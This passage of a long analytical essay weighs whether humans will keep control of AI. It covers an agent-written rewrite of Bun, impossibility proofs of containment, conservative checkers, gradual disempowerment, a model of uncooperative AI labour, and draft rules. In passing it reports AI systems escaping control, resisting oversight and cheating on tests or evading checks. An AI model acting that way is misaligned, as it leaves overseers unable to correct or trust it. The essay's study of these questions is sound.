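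Version 1.4.1 then introduced new faults, and the team released another version the next day. The team explained that Bun's bundler, which combines files, could give two variables the same name. Projects that used Elysia, a web framework, would not start. In other cases the bundled program could run normally but compute wrong values, like the silent errors Csmith found in C compilers. The team added a test for the naming fault. The Zig version also had many bugs, and nobody has published a comparison that would show whether faults now appear more often.

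### The three conditions

The Bun rewrite did best on specification. The old program defined almost everything the new one should do, and the tests let a computer check over a million of those details. Willison quotes the programmer Paul Dix, who thinks people understate the achievement when they say the agents merely had something to compare against. Dix argues that agents can produce very complex software wherever people can build a way to verify it.

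That may be so, but people had already spent years building it for Bun. The team has since found other jobs of the same kind. In *Bun v1.4.3*, Sumner (2026) describes a new TypeScript checker that is also a port of an existing program and passes all of TypeScript's own conformance tests. The owner of the billing firm has no such standard.

The translation was good, but it fell well short of what CompCert offers because nobody proved that the two versions behave alike. The differences that got through were in places that the tests didn't cover and the reviewers didn't check. This is probably good enough for a tool whose developers can release a fix the next day, but it would not be for the software in a medical pump.

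People can still inspect and correct Bun, but mostly indirectly. They find faults through tests, automated searches for crashes, and complaints from a very large user base, and agents write many of the repairs. In the three months between merge and stable release, willing users could try the new version while others stayed on the old one. These are normal software practices, so they count in favour of the view that people will stay in control by default, at least for a widely used program whose faults mostly become apparent.

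It is less clear how well the team could manage without agents. Sumner says anyone who understands the Zig code can understand the Rust, which is believable for a line-by-line translation. But the team plans to gradually rewrite the code in a more natural Rust style, and it keeps adding features that the Zig version never had. As these changes accumulate, knowing the Zig code will be less help in understanding the Rust.

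## Proofs that full control is impossible, and what they show

Bun's team tested the new version against the old one but did not prove that the two behave alike. Some researchers argue that no amount of engineering could supply such a proof for advanced AI, and that full control is mathematically impossible.

### Telling a car to stop

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy makes the broadest version of the claim in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). He considers whether people could remain safely in control of the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He accepts that people can fully control a simple system, such as an unchanging program that plays tic-tac-toe.

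To control a system, an operator has to influence it, find out what state it is in, and predict how it will respond. But some systems have states that no signal can bring about, and some have internal states that cannot be worked out from their outputs. On prediction, Yampolskiy cites Conant and Ashby's theorem that a regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be a model of the system it regulates. The argument is that people cannot model something far more intelligent than themselves, so they cannot control it.

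But the theorem describes the best possible regulator, and useful ones often fall well short of that. Ashby himself pointed out that a regulator that responds to errors can never be perfect. A thermostat, for example, would have no signal to act on if it held the temperature exactly constant. It acts only when the temperature has drifted, but it still keeps a house warm.

Yampolskiy distinguishes four kinds of control by what a self-driving car might do when its passenger says "Please stop the car!"

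| Kind of control | What the car does | What the passenger still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops at once, even in the middle of a highway | That the car stops, and when |
| Implicit | Stops at the first safe place, such as the shoulder | That the car stops soon |
| Aligned | Infers that the passenger probably needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop | The purpose of stopping, if the car has guessed it correctly |
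| Delegated | Stops at a gym without waiting for an order, because the passenger could use the exercise | Nothing |

The human decides less at each step from explicit to delegated control. Yampolskiy argues that people can have safety or control but cannot be certain of both. Under explicit control, the AI carries out even foolish or malicious orders. Under delegated control, the AI may protect people, but they are no longer in charge. The two kinds in between trade some control for some safety and guarantee neither.

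Passengers can be better off deciding less, though. Few people who ask a car to stop want to be hit from behind, so implicit control serves most passengers better than explicit control does. Aligned control is riskier, because the car may guess that a passenger wants a rest stop when the passenger has smelled smoke. The danger then depends on whether a second order can correct the car's guess. Only delegated control takes away the passenger's ability to set a goal.

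To prove that explicit control cannot be complete, Yampolskiy imagines giving an AI the order "Disobey!" The AI can obey only by disobeying, and if it disobeys, it has carried out the order. The paradox, which resembles "This sentence is false", shows that no AI can follow every order, but neither can a soldier or a well-trained dog. Control concerns attainable goals, and this order doesn't set one, so the billing firm loses nothing it wants if its AI can't follow it.

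Yampolskiy concludes that nobody can have complete control and complete safety with 100% certainty. He allows that a system that trades some capability for some control could still be very useful and carry only limited risk. But he rejects this compromise for threats to human existence because he considers partial safety meaningless there. That is a judgement about acceptable risk rather than a theorem. A one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe is much safer than a one-in-ten chance, though neither guarantees safety.

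### Why a perfect harm-checker cannot exist

A more exact argument starts from the halting problem, which asks whether a given program, run on a given input, will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no general method can answer this for every program. Suppose somebody had written a checker that always finishes and always gives the right answer. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on the program's own text and does the opposite of what the checker predicts. It loops forever if the answer is "stops", and stops if the answer is "runs forever". The checker is wrong about this program either way, so no such checker can exist.

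Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, turn this into a result about harm.

1. Suppose a perfect harm-checker exists. Given any program *R* and data *D*, Harm(*R*, *D*) always finishes, and correctly reports whether running *R* on *D* would harm people.
2. Take any program *T* and input *I*. Build a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs *T* on *I*, sealed off from the world, and then carries out an action that harms people.
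3. If *T* stops, HaltHarm goes on to do the harm. If *T* runs forever, HaltHarm never gets that far.
4. The harm-checker's verdict on HaltHarm therefore also reveals whether *T* stops.
5. This works for every *T* and *I*, so the harm-checker would solve the halting problem. Nothing can do that, so no perfect harm-checker exists.

Alfonseca and colleagues define containing a superintelligence as running a program only when it is harmless, which requires checking whether it would cause harm. They conclude that no algorithm can guarantee containment in every case.

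A short program based on Goldbach's conjecture illustrates the difficulty of such cases. The conjecture states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and mathematicians had neither proved nor refuted it by November 2026. An agent could give the billing firm a program that tries the even numbers in turn and publishes every customer's bank details if it finds an exception. The program is safe if and only if the conjecture is true. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, ran a similar program on every even number up to 2,000,004, and it did nothing harmful. Longer tests would not show whether the program is safe either, unless one found an exception.

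Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result from harm to any property of what programs do, as long as some programs have it and others don't. No general method can decide, for every program, whether it has that property. One example is "never emails a customer who has already paid". The theorem doesn't cover "has fewer than 100 lines", because that concerns the program's text, and anyone can check it by counting the lines.

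Some rules are harder to check than others. Pérez-Acle asks what we could establish with evidence that a machine can check in finite time.

| Rule | Can evidence expose every program that breaks it? | Can evidence clear every program that keeps it? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden action | Yes | No |
| Never let the published output depend on a secret | No | No |
| Give every customer an answer eventually | No | No |

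Anyone who watches a program for long enough will see a forbidden action if there is one, but they can't conclude from a clean record so far that the next step will be allowed. Secrecy is harder to check, because an observer has to run the program with two different secrets and compare what it publishes. If one run has published less than the other, the observer can't tell whether it has stopped, which would be a leak, or is just slow. This fits the earlier suspicion that negative goals are the easiest to lose.

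The halting problem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, because their memory is limited. In principle, a checker could run a program until it stopped or returned to an earlier state. But a program with only 300 bits of memory has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Pérez-Acle also considers programs with a time limit. Any checker that is always right about them must, for some programs, take roughly as long as running the program for the full time allowed, so a firm could just as well run the program in a sandbox and watch.

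### Checkers that refuse what they cannot prove

All these theorems concern methods that must give the right answer for every possible program. An engineer needs an answer only about the program they are building, and can design it to be easy to check. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept that nobody can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned. They propose building AIs from operations already proved sound, so that the guarantee comes from the design. CompCert's developers did something similar when they wrote a compiler and its correctness proof together.

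A checker can also refuse whatever it cannot prove safe. Programmers already use one every day, the type checker inside a compiler, which makes sure that a program doesn't use text where it needs a number, for instance. Rust's type checker rejects this line:

```
let grace_days: i32 = if 1 + 1 == 2 { 30 } else { "thirty" };
```

The line sets the number of days before an invoice counts as late. One plus one is always two, so the program would always use the number 30, never reach the word "thirty", and run without error. The type checker rejects it anyway, because it requires both branches to supply a number and doesn't work out which one will run. Working that out would be easy here, but nobody would know how to do it if the condition were a search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture.

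The Rust Book, the language's standard guide, calls this approach conservative. If the compiler accepted incorrect programs, nobody could rely on its guarantees. When it rejects a correct one, "the programmer will be inconvenienced, but nothing catastrophic can occur". In this case, the programmer only has to replace one word with a number.

Such a checker does not contradict the theorems, because it gives up on being right about every safe program. Pérez-Acle states exactly what it has to achieve. Let *P* be all the safe programs, *O* the ones that the operator needs to run, and *A* the ones that the checker admits. The operator needs only

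*O* ⊆ *A* ⊆ *P*

which means that the checker admits everything necessary and nothing unsafe. The billing firm needs programs that read invoices and draft reminders. It can live with a checker that turns away a harmless search for prime numbers. Linux already has a checker of this kind for small programs that extend its kernel, and it rejects any that it cannot prove safe.

The share of programs that can be certified without error depends on the rule being checked. Pérez-Acle examined all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions in a toy language. Methods that never gave a wrong verdict could certify 98.2% of them for safety, meaning that the program never performs a forbidden action. For secrecy, the figure was 42.6%, even among programs whose true status was known.

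Hard cases were also rare among programs that nobody had designed to be hard. In a sample of 2.2 million random programs, about 1.6% were unsafe, and a trial run of 128 steps exposed all of them. Programs that defeat a checker are mostly written to do so. This is reassuring for a firm whose agent makes unintentional mistakes, but less so if training has rewarded the agent for getting past checks, as it sometimes does.

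### Preventing harm without predicting it

An operator can often prevent an action without knowing whether a program would ever have attempted it. If HaltHarm has no harmful action available, it is harmless whether or not *T* ever stops. The billing firm can protect bank details without settling Goldbach's conjecture. It can run the suspicious program on a computer that doesn't hold them, or have a trusted monitor of the kind Foster recommends block any attempt to publish them.

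So people can fail to control everything and still control what matters. Alfonseca and colleagues partly concede this. They note that people run billions of programs without any formal guarantee, and that nobody can prove that opening a phone application won't start a chain of events that ends in nuclear war. People still use their phones, with good reason. Alfonseca and colleagues doubt only that the same practical confidence would be justified for a superintelligence.

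The doubt is reasonable, because the proofs treat harm as a single labelled instruction that an engineer could find and remove. Real agents do harm through ordinary actions, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and the same action may be helpful in one situation and ruinous in another. Removing all of these actions would make an agent safe but useless to the firm.

### Systems that are general and keep changing

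Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated the reply about checkable programs. They write that formal verification works for narrow tasks such as scheduling trains, but that a machine meant to help with epidemics or poverty has to be able to run any program and take in the state of the world. They think restricting such a machine enough to verify it would make it useless for the problems people most want it to solve.

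Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, considers AI systems that rewrite themselves. Someone might verify a fixed system, but a system that rewrites itself soon becomes a different one. Gumbau Mezquita proves that no general method can tell, from the fact that the current version is safe, whether the next version will be. The proof again applies Rice's theorem, this time to the property of staying safe after a rewrite. Gumbau Mezquita uses the result against Melo and colleagues, since a guarantee for one finite design does not cover the next one. Gumbau Mezquita also argues that a second AI acting as supervisor doesn't help, because a supervisor able to audit a general AI must itself be general and so needs its own supervisor.

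But this theorem, too, is about every possible rewrite. An operator could require each new version to pass a conservative check before it runs, and keep the old version if it fails. Gumbau Mezquita fairly describes measures like this as sacrifices of generality, speed or exactness. The dispute is then about whether operators will accept those sacrifices, and a company in a hurry may refuse for commercial reasons.

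The argument for an endless chain of supervisors also assumes that each supervisor must work out the answer itself. Proof-carrying code removes that need by requiring whoever writes a program to supply a proof that it is safe. Finding the proof may take great intelligence, but a small, fixed program can check it. A simple supervisor can therefore check the work of a much cleverer author, provided that people have stated exactly what "safe" means.

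For today's trained networks, that proviso is a bigger obstacle than the halting problem. A language model computes each word in a limited number of steps, so the computation always stops. But people lack an exact definition of the behaviour they want, and a way to prove such a complicated property of a network with billions of weights. Both problems might stay unsolved for a long time, but nobody has proved that they must.

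### Ellen and Landry's argument

Remmelt Ellen, who writes about AI safety, and the philosopher Forrest Landry go further and argue that even a superintelligence that started with the right goals could not keep to them. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* (2024), a summary that Ellen helped to edit, sets out the reasoning in nine steps, which reduce to five.

1. No system can fully sense, model or control its surroundings. Machinery that repairs, upgrades and copies itself will therefore have effects that it did not foresee.
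2. Some of its parts will come to act in ways that favour their own growth. Natural selection will favour those parts, much as it favours cancer cells that evade the immune system.
3. Holding this process back takes more control than any system could have.
4. The conditions that machines need are deadly to living things. Making computer chips, for example, takes lethal temperatures and chemicals.
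5. In the long run, the machinery will therefore make the Earth uninhabitable, whatever goals people gave it.

A later series of posts, *Substrate Needs Convergence*, presents this as impossible in principle and concludes that the only safe option is not to build such a system.

The argument depends mostly on its third step. The 2024 summary, whose author takes no side, explicitly leaves this step unproved, and supporters in the comments agreed that it was the crux. When a reader asked for the proof, one supporter answered that conveying it takes long conversations with patient people. Unfamiliar arguments can be slow to explain, but others have little reason to treat the step as established until they can inspect the proof.

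The summary supports the step by comparing a gas with three bodies orbiting one another. The gas's pressure is easy to predict because the random movements of its atoms average out, while the bodies' paths are hard to predict because tiny errors grow. If the world is more like the three bodies, even a superintelligence will lose track of what its actions cause. But engineers often choose to work in conditions where errors cancel, as chip designers do when they run erratic transistors as simple switches.

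One commenter also objected that if the proof relies on unlimited time, it shows little, since everything possible happens eventually, and that a superintelligence would fail in this way only if it neglected to monitor itself. A defender replied that the argument doesn't need unlimited time and that no amount of monitoring would be enough. Another commenter saw no reason why small errors must build up to a breakdown, since people, despite their flaws, run some systems with very low failure rates. In any case, the argument is about machinery that can build and maintain itself without people, which is very different from an agent that sends out reminders.

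### Which premise the proofs support

The theorems support the third premise of the argument from abstraction, that the operator cannot check every choice. Their support for the first half of that premise is very strong, because no amount of money, time or intelligence will produce a checker that is right about every program.

The impossibility proofs apply just as well to a program written by hand in machine code. A programmer in 1955 who had chosen every instruction in a program that searched for exceptions to Goldbach's conjecture could not have said whether it would ever stop. Adding a compiler, a network or a chain of agents doesn't make this limit any stricter, so the limit can't be a reason for control to weaken over time. The theorems also don't show that the choices people fail to check are the ones that put their goals at risk.

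Two of Pérez-Acle's results do depend on size. A checker that is always right needs roughly as much memory as the programs it judges. And the simplest safety test accepted 71.9% of the safe toy systems with three possible states, but only 47.3% of those with five. Together, these results suggest that as systems grow, checking them takes more memory or rejects more of the safe ones. But the test was very crude, since it rejected any system that contained the forbidden action at all, and neither result shows whether better methods will work well enough on larger systems.

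Yampolskiy claims that control falls as capability rises, but his paper illustrates this with two curves that aren't based on measurements. In Gray Swan's figures for public models, some of the most capable models cheated least, which doesn't fit such a simple curve. Ellen and Landry also predict that control will decline over time, but their prediction depends on the step they haven't yet proved publicly.

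## From one program to a whole society

Even if every operator keeps enough control of their own agents, people in general could still lose control of things that no single operator decides. For example, a firm whose agents do exactly what its owner wants may still have aims that clash with everyone else's. Chin and colleagues allow for this, because in their account a group, or even all of humanity, can have or lose control, just as a person can.

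### How competition weakens human influence

Suppose two firms each charge $5 to chase an invoice, and each pays a clerk to read every complaint before the next reminder goes out. One gives the complaints to an AI agent and cuts its price to $4. The other has to do the same or lose its clients. Soon both charge $4, and neither has gained on the other. Both owners still control their own software and might like to have the clerks back, but whichever rehires first would lose clients and go out of business.

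In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control of a whole society in a similar way. Gradual disempowerment is a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation, without any AI seizing power. The argument has five steps.

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well today, partly because people steer them on purpose by voting, striking or choosing what to buy.
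2. They also serve people because they need them. Firms need workers, and customers with wages to spend. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers.
3. As AI becomes better and cheaper at these roles, organisations that insist on close human oversight lose out to those that hand over more.
4. Institutions that no longer need people have less reason to serve them, and people have less to bargain with.
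5. A loss in one area weakens the defences in others. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the profits on shaping laws and public opinion.

The second step is the most original. States that needed educated workers and willing soldiers had a reason to fund schools and extend political rights, but a state that lived on taxes from AI profits would have much less reason to listen to its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues think people underrate states' dependence on their citizens because nobody has ever seen a society without it. That also makes it hard to test how much this dependence matters.

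They describe a milder and a harsher outcome. In the milder one, people may be richer than ever but have less and less say in what the economy produces. In the harsher one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford some necessities. The milder outcome is compatible with everything advocates of abstraction say about individuals, as the argument over Bun showed. Each person could command more software and more goods while people collectively had less control.

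The share of the economy that goes to pay for work is one sign to watch. Kulveit and colleagues put the American share at about 60% and say it has been stable for over a century. *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, 2026) uses a different measure, employees' pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income. That share was 49.6% in the third quarter of 2026, which put the year on course to be the first below half since records began in 1929. The argument predicts a falling share, but many things besides AI can lower it, and an economy that pays half its income to employees still depends heavily on them.

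### Takeover with an easy technical fix

In the dispute over "white boxes", Byrnes questioned whether control is technically easy. He thought a takeover by uncontrolled AI was likely even if control is easy, because an easy solution doesn't help if people don't use it.

Byrnes argued that somebody will eventually build an AI that strongly pursues a result its maker badly wants, such as more efficient solar cells, money or victory in a war. Others will build such an AI because they think it wrong to make AIs that only serve, because they trust a safeguard that doesn't work, or just to see what happens. If the AI puts its goal ahead of obedience and is capable enough, it will escape control. He therefore expected a world with both supervised AIs and ruthless unsupervised ones. What happens next would depend on regulation and on whether defending is easier than attacking, and he stressed how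 uncertain that is.

Kulveit and colleagues' argument requires only ordinary firms under pressure, not a rogue AI. Byrnes's argument requires only a few reckless developers, but their AI has to be strong enough to beat everyone else's. In the comments, Ryan Greenblatt suggested that people could use controlled AIs of roughly human ability to speed up safety research. Vladimir Nesov replied that if safety research is losing a race with AI development, speeding up both doesn't obviously help. Greenblatt's suggestion works only if finding a lasting safety method takes less work than building an uncontrollable AI, and nobody knows whether it does.

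### The case for normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the fullest opposing case in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which brought great changes over decades while people remained in charge. They see AI as a tool that people "can and should remain in control of", and think this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs.

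Much of their confidence comes from the slow pace of change. After a method is invented, companies have to build products with it, people have to start using them, and organisations have to rearrange themselves to benefit. Electricity barely affected productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first generating station, until factory owners redesigned their buildings and jobs around it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. A sepsis-prediction tool from the company Epic looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

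Narayanan and Kapoor also think people argue too much about two extremes: relying on the AI to behave well and having a person approve every action. They expect little from either. The options in between include audits, monitors that call a person only when something looks wrong, circuit breakers that halt a system at a set limit, permissions restricted to what the task needs, and actions that people can reverse. The two predict that controlling AI will become a growing part of people's jobs, much as factory workers went from making things by hand to running machines.

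They accept that companies sometimes cut corners on safety to get ahead of competitors, as steamboat, mining and meatpacking firms once did. Such races happen when somebody else bears the cost of accidents, and they end when regulation makes the companies bear it. Among makers of self-driving cars, Waymo was cautious and got ahead, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its unit. An AI that took orders dangerously literally would fail at minor jobs long before anybody trusted it with major ones.

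Narayanan and Kapoor nevertheless concede part of the argument from competition. They write that requiring a person to approve every action tends to produce either a rubber stamp or a system "outcompeted by a less safe solution". That is what happened to the two billing firms' clerks. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the loss of control to stop there, with firms keeping the cheaper forms of control because badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be profitable.

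The commercial evidence so far is mixed. Publishing cheating rates gives better-controlled models an advantage in the market, but Anthropic chose the version of Mythos 5 that its staff found more usable over one better trained to give up on impossible tasks.

Narayanan and Kapoor themselves raise the hardest case for their argument. Market pressure did little to make social media companies careful, because social harms, unlike car crashes, are hard to trace to a particular product. A slow loss of human influence would be at least as hard to trace. They take related harms such as concentrated power and democratic decline very seriously, but think them unlikely to threaten humanity's existence. They also leave out military AI, where pressure to hand over decisions may be strongest.

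### Later replies

In September 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor warned in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, against confusing access to AI with use of it. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. They also wrote that controlling AI without aligning it did not seem particularly hard. Scott Alexander's reply for the AI Futures Project, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, disputes both the claim that AI will spread slowly and the claim that control without alignment is enough. Alexander had helped write "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI transforms the world within years.

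That November, Narayanan and Kapoor published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk with three of the scenario's authors. All five agreed that alignment is unsolved, that AIs will continue to be misaligned in ways that tests often miss, and that no current AI should have autonomous control of critical systems. This leaves a much narrower dispute about other safeguards, which Narayanan and Kapoor expect to hold and the scenario's authors expect to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. Narayanan and Kapoor also accepted that their view would have failed if AI that can do virtually everything the best people do, but faster and cheaper, came into use within a decade.

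They have kept a similar exception since. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defends the framework "unless and until" there is a break such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. He doubts, however, that any laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still expect human and organisational change to set the pace, but say that institutions need serious reform. The exception now looks less remote than it did in 2025, because the head of Google DeepMind already credits AI with helping to build its successors.

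### What adoption since then shows

AI has certainly spread. LeadDev's *AI governance is now an engineering problem* (2026) cites a McKinsey survey in which 88% of organisations used AI in at least one business function. But a company that only uses AI to transcribe its meetings counts the same in that figure as one that runs on agents, so the figure does not rebut the point about access and use.

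Software has changed much faster than factories did after Edison. The AI-written share of Google's new code has tripled since October 2024. The joint statement predicted that AI short of the most advanced kind would be unable to work autonomously for long, yet half a year later 64 agents were rewriting Bun under one engineer. People remain involved in most of Google's code changes, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but it is less certain that this involvement amounts to control. LeadDev describes a case in which approvals existed but nobody could trace what had changed or why, so the organisation had lost the information it needed to use its authority.

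Individuals hand over judgement as well as work. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used automated analysis to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's value judgements, or lead the user to act against their own values. An example of the third is sending a partner a message that Claude wrote in full. Severe cases were rare, at about one conversation in 1,300 for beliefs, one in 2,100 for value judgements and one in 6,000 for actions. They were more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and became more common over time.

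Those rates measure the potential for harm, since the researchers mostly couldn't see what users did afterwards. Nearly all conversations are unaffected even at the highest rate, but a service with a million conversations a day would still have about 770 such cases daily. More troublingly, users rated these conversations more highly than others. A company that trained its models to please customers would have a commercial reason to produce more of them, which is a reason to doubt that the market will keep people in control.

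### A model of the contest to build AI

In 2026 EleutherAI, an AI research group, tried to quantify a narrower question, whether the AI labour that builds new AI will stay cooperative with human oversight. Its model divides this labour into two pools connected by four processes. Cooperative labour helps produce successors that people can oversee and correct, while uncooperative labour produces successors that resist.

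- **Propagation.** Each pool produces more work of its own kind. The central estimate gives neither an advantage.
- **Leakage.** People and cooperative AI accidentally produce some uncooperative AI. Nothing leaks the other way.
- **Repair.** People and cooperative AI build tools that find uncooperative work and stop or correct it.
- **Evasion.** Uncooperative AI finds ways around the tools, and growing automation makes all the work harder to watch.

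A simplified version shows how these interact. Suppose human labour has become negligible, a share *k* of cooperative effort leaks, and repairs turn a share *f* of would-be uncooperative work into cooperative work. The uncooperative share *q* then settles where

*q* = (1 − *f*)(*k*(1 − *q*) + *q*)

which gives *q* = (1 − *f*)*k* / (*f* + (1 − *f*)*k*). With made-up inputs, the long-run results are these:

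| Share repaired | Leakage of 5% | Leakage of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 31% | 47% |
| 25% | 13% | 23% |
| 50% | 5% | 9% |

Without repair, even slight leakage eventually puts everything in the uncooperative pool, because nothing moves back out. In the full model, *f* also changes, because a larger uncooperative pool produces more evasion, which leaves less of the work open to repair.

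In EleutherAI's central run, the uncooperative share of the labour starts at 5% and settles at about 25%. It passes 10%, which EleutherAI somewhat arbitrarily treats as the start of high risk, about 1.4 years after AI starts contributing as much to AI development as people do. The share would stay just under 10% if leakage were half the estimate, if uncooperative systems propagated about 30% less effectively than cooperative ones, or if detection and repair were three to six times as effective. With slightly worse inputs, uncooperative systems take over the whole labour pool.

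The 25% figure is therefore an unreliable forecast. EleutherAI says that the evidence for several of the most important inputs is weak, and that the model treats all the misbehaviour seen today as if it passed itself on to later systems, which it doesn't. If only a fraction ever does, the pool of uncooperative systems stays small. Other simplifications make the model too optimistic. For example, it ignores the chance that a few unusually effective uncooperative systems come to dominate.

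The model is more useful for deciding what to measure. EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?* recommends keeping old AI systems and retesting them with newer methods to find out how much the original tests missed. The results would matter because the model's safe and dangerous paths can look alike early on.

The central run is also a default in a very strict sense, because nobody in it reacts. Even if misbehaviour soared, no company would move money into safety and no government would step in. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, similarly objects that the feedback loops described by Kulveit and colleagues only make things worse, so society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. People have rarely responded to disruptive technology that way. They also act on what they expect, as when fear of a bank's failure causes the failure,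 so a backlash could come well before the most capable AI does.

Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but they expect companies enriched by AI to use their wealth to fight it. Jedlička gives a reason to think a smooth, unopposed decline is less likely, but not a reason to count on a good outcome, because Jedlička also expects serious social conflict. Someone would also have to organise the opposition, which takes much more than ordinary engineering and commercial practice.

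### When control is written into rules

By late 2026, companies and legislators had begun to draft rules that put human control first. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026) describes a draft code that Microsoft published in September for its own models. The code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It requires a model to accept being shut down, and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

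*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares the three major proposals that members of Congress had put forward by 4 December, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for unintended actions that harm third parties, and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow.

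No law required Microsoft to write its draft code of conduct. The company expects customers to want controllable AI and is acting on that expectation, as Narayanan and Kapoor predict. But a developer has to rank control above finishing the task only because the two conflict, and the agents that cheated in tests had often put finishing first. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and it plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. For now, the draft records what the company intends and is little evidence of how its models behave.

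The bills that would let the government block a model are more clearly outside the default. If Congress passes one and it works, people will have stayed in control because legislators acted. Yet safety checks that regulators once had to impose on airlines are now ordinary practice, and someone looking only at today's airlines might think the industry had always done them.

Narayanan and Kapoor's historical examples follow this pattern. Steamboats and meatpacking became safer after governments intervened, which is good evidence that societies can keep control of powerful technology but poor evidence that they do so without trying. They want regulation to reinforce the market, and describe their view as a prescription as well as a prediction.

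Timing may matter more than it did for steamboats. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. In EleutherAI's central run, uncooperative work goes from an early stage to the high-risk line in slightly less than 18 months, starting when AI contributes as much to its own development as people do.
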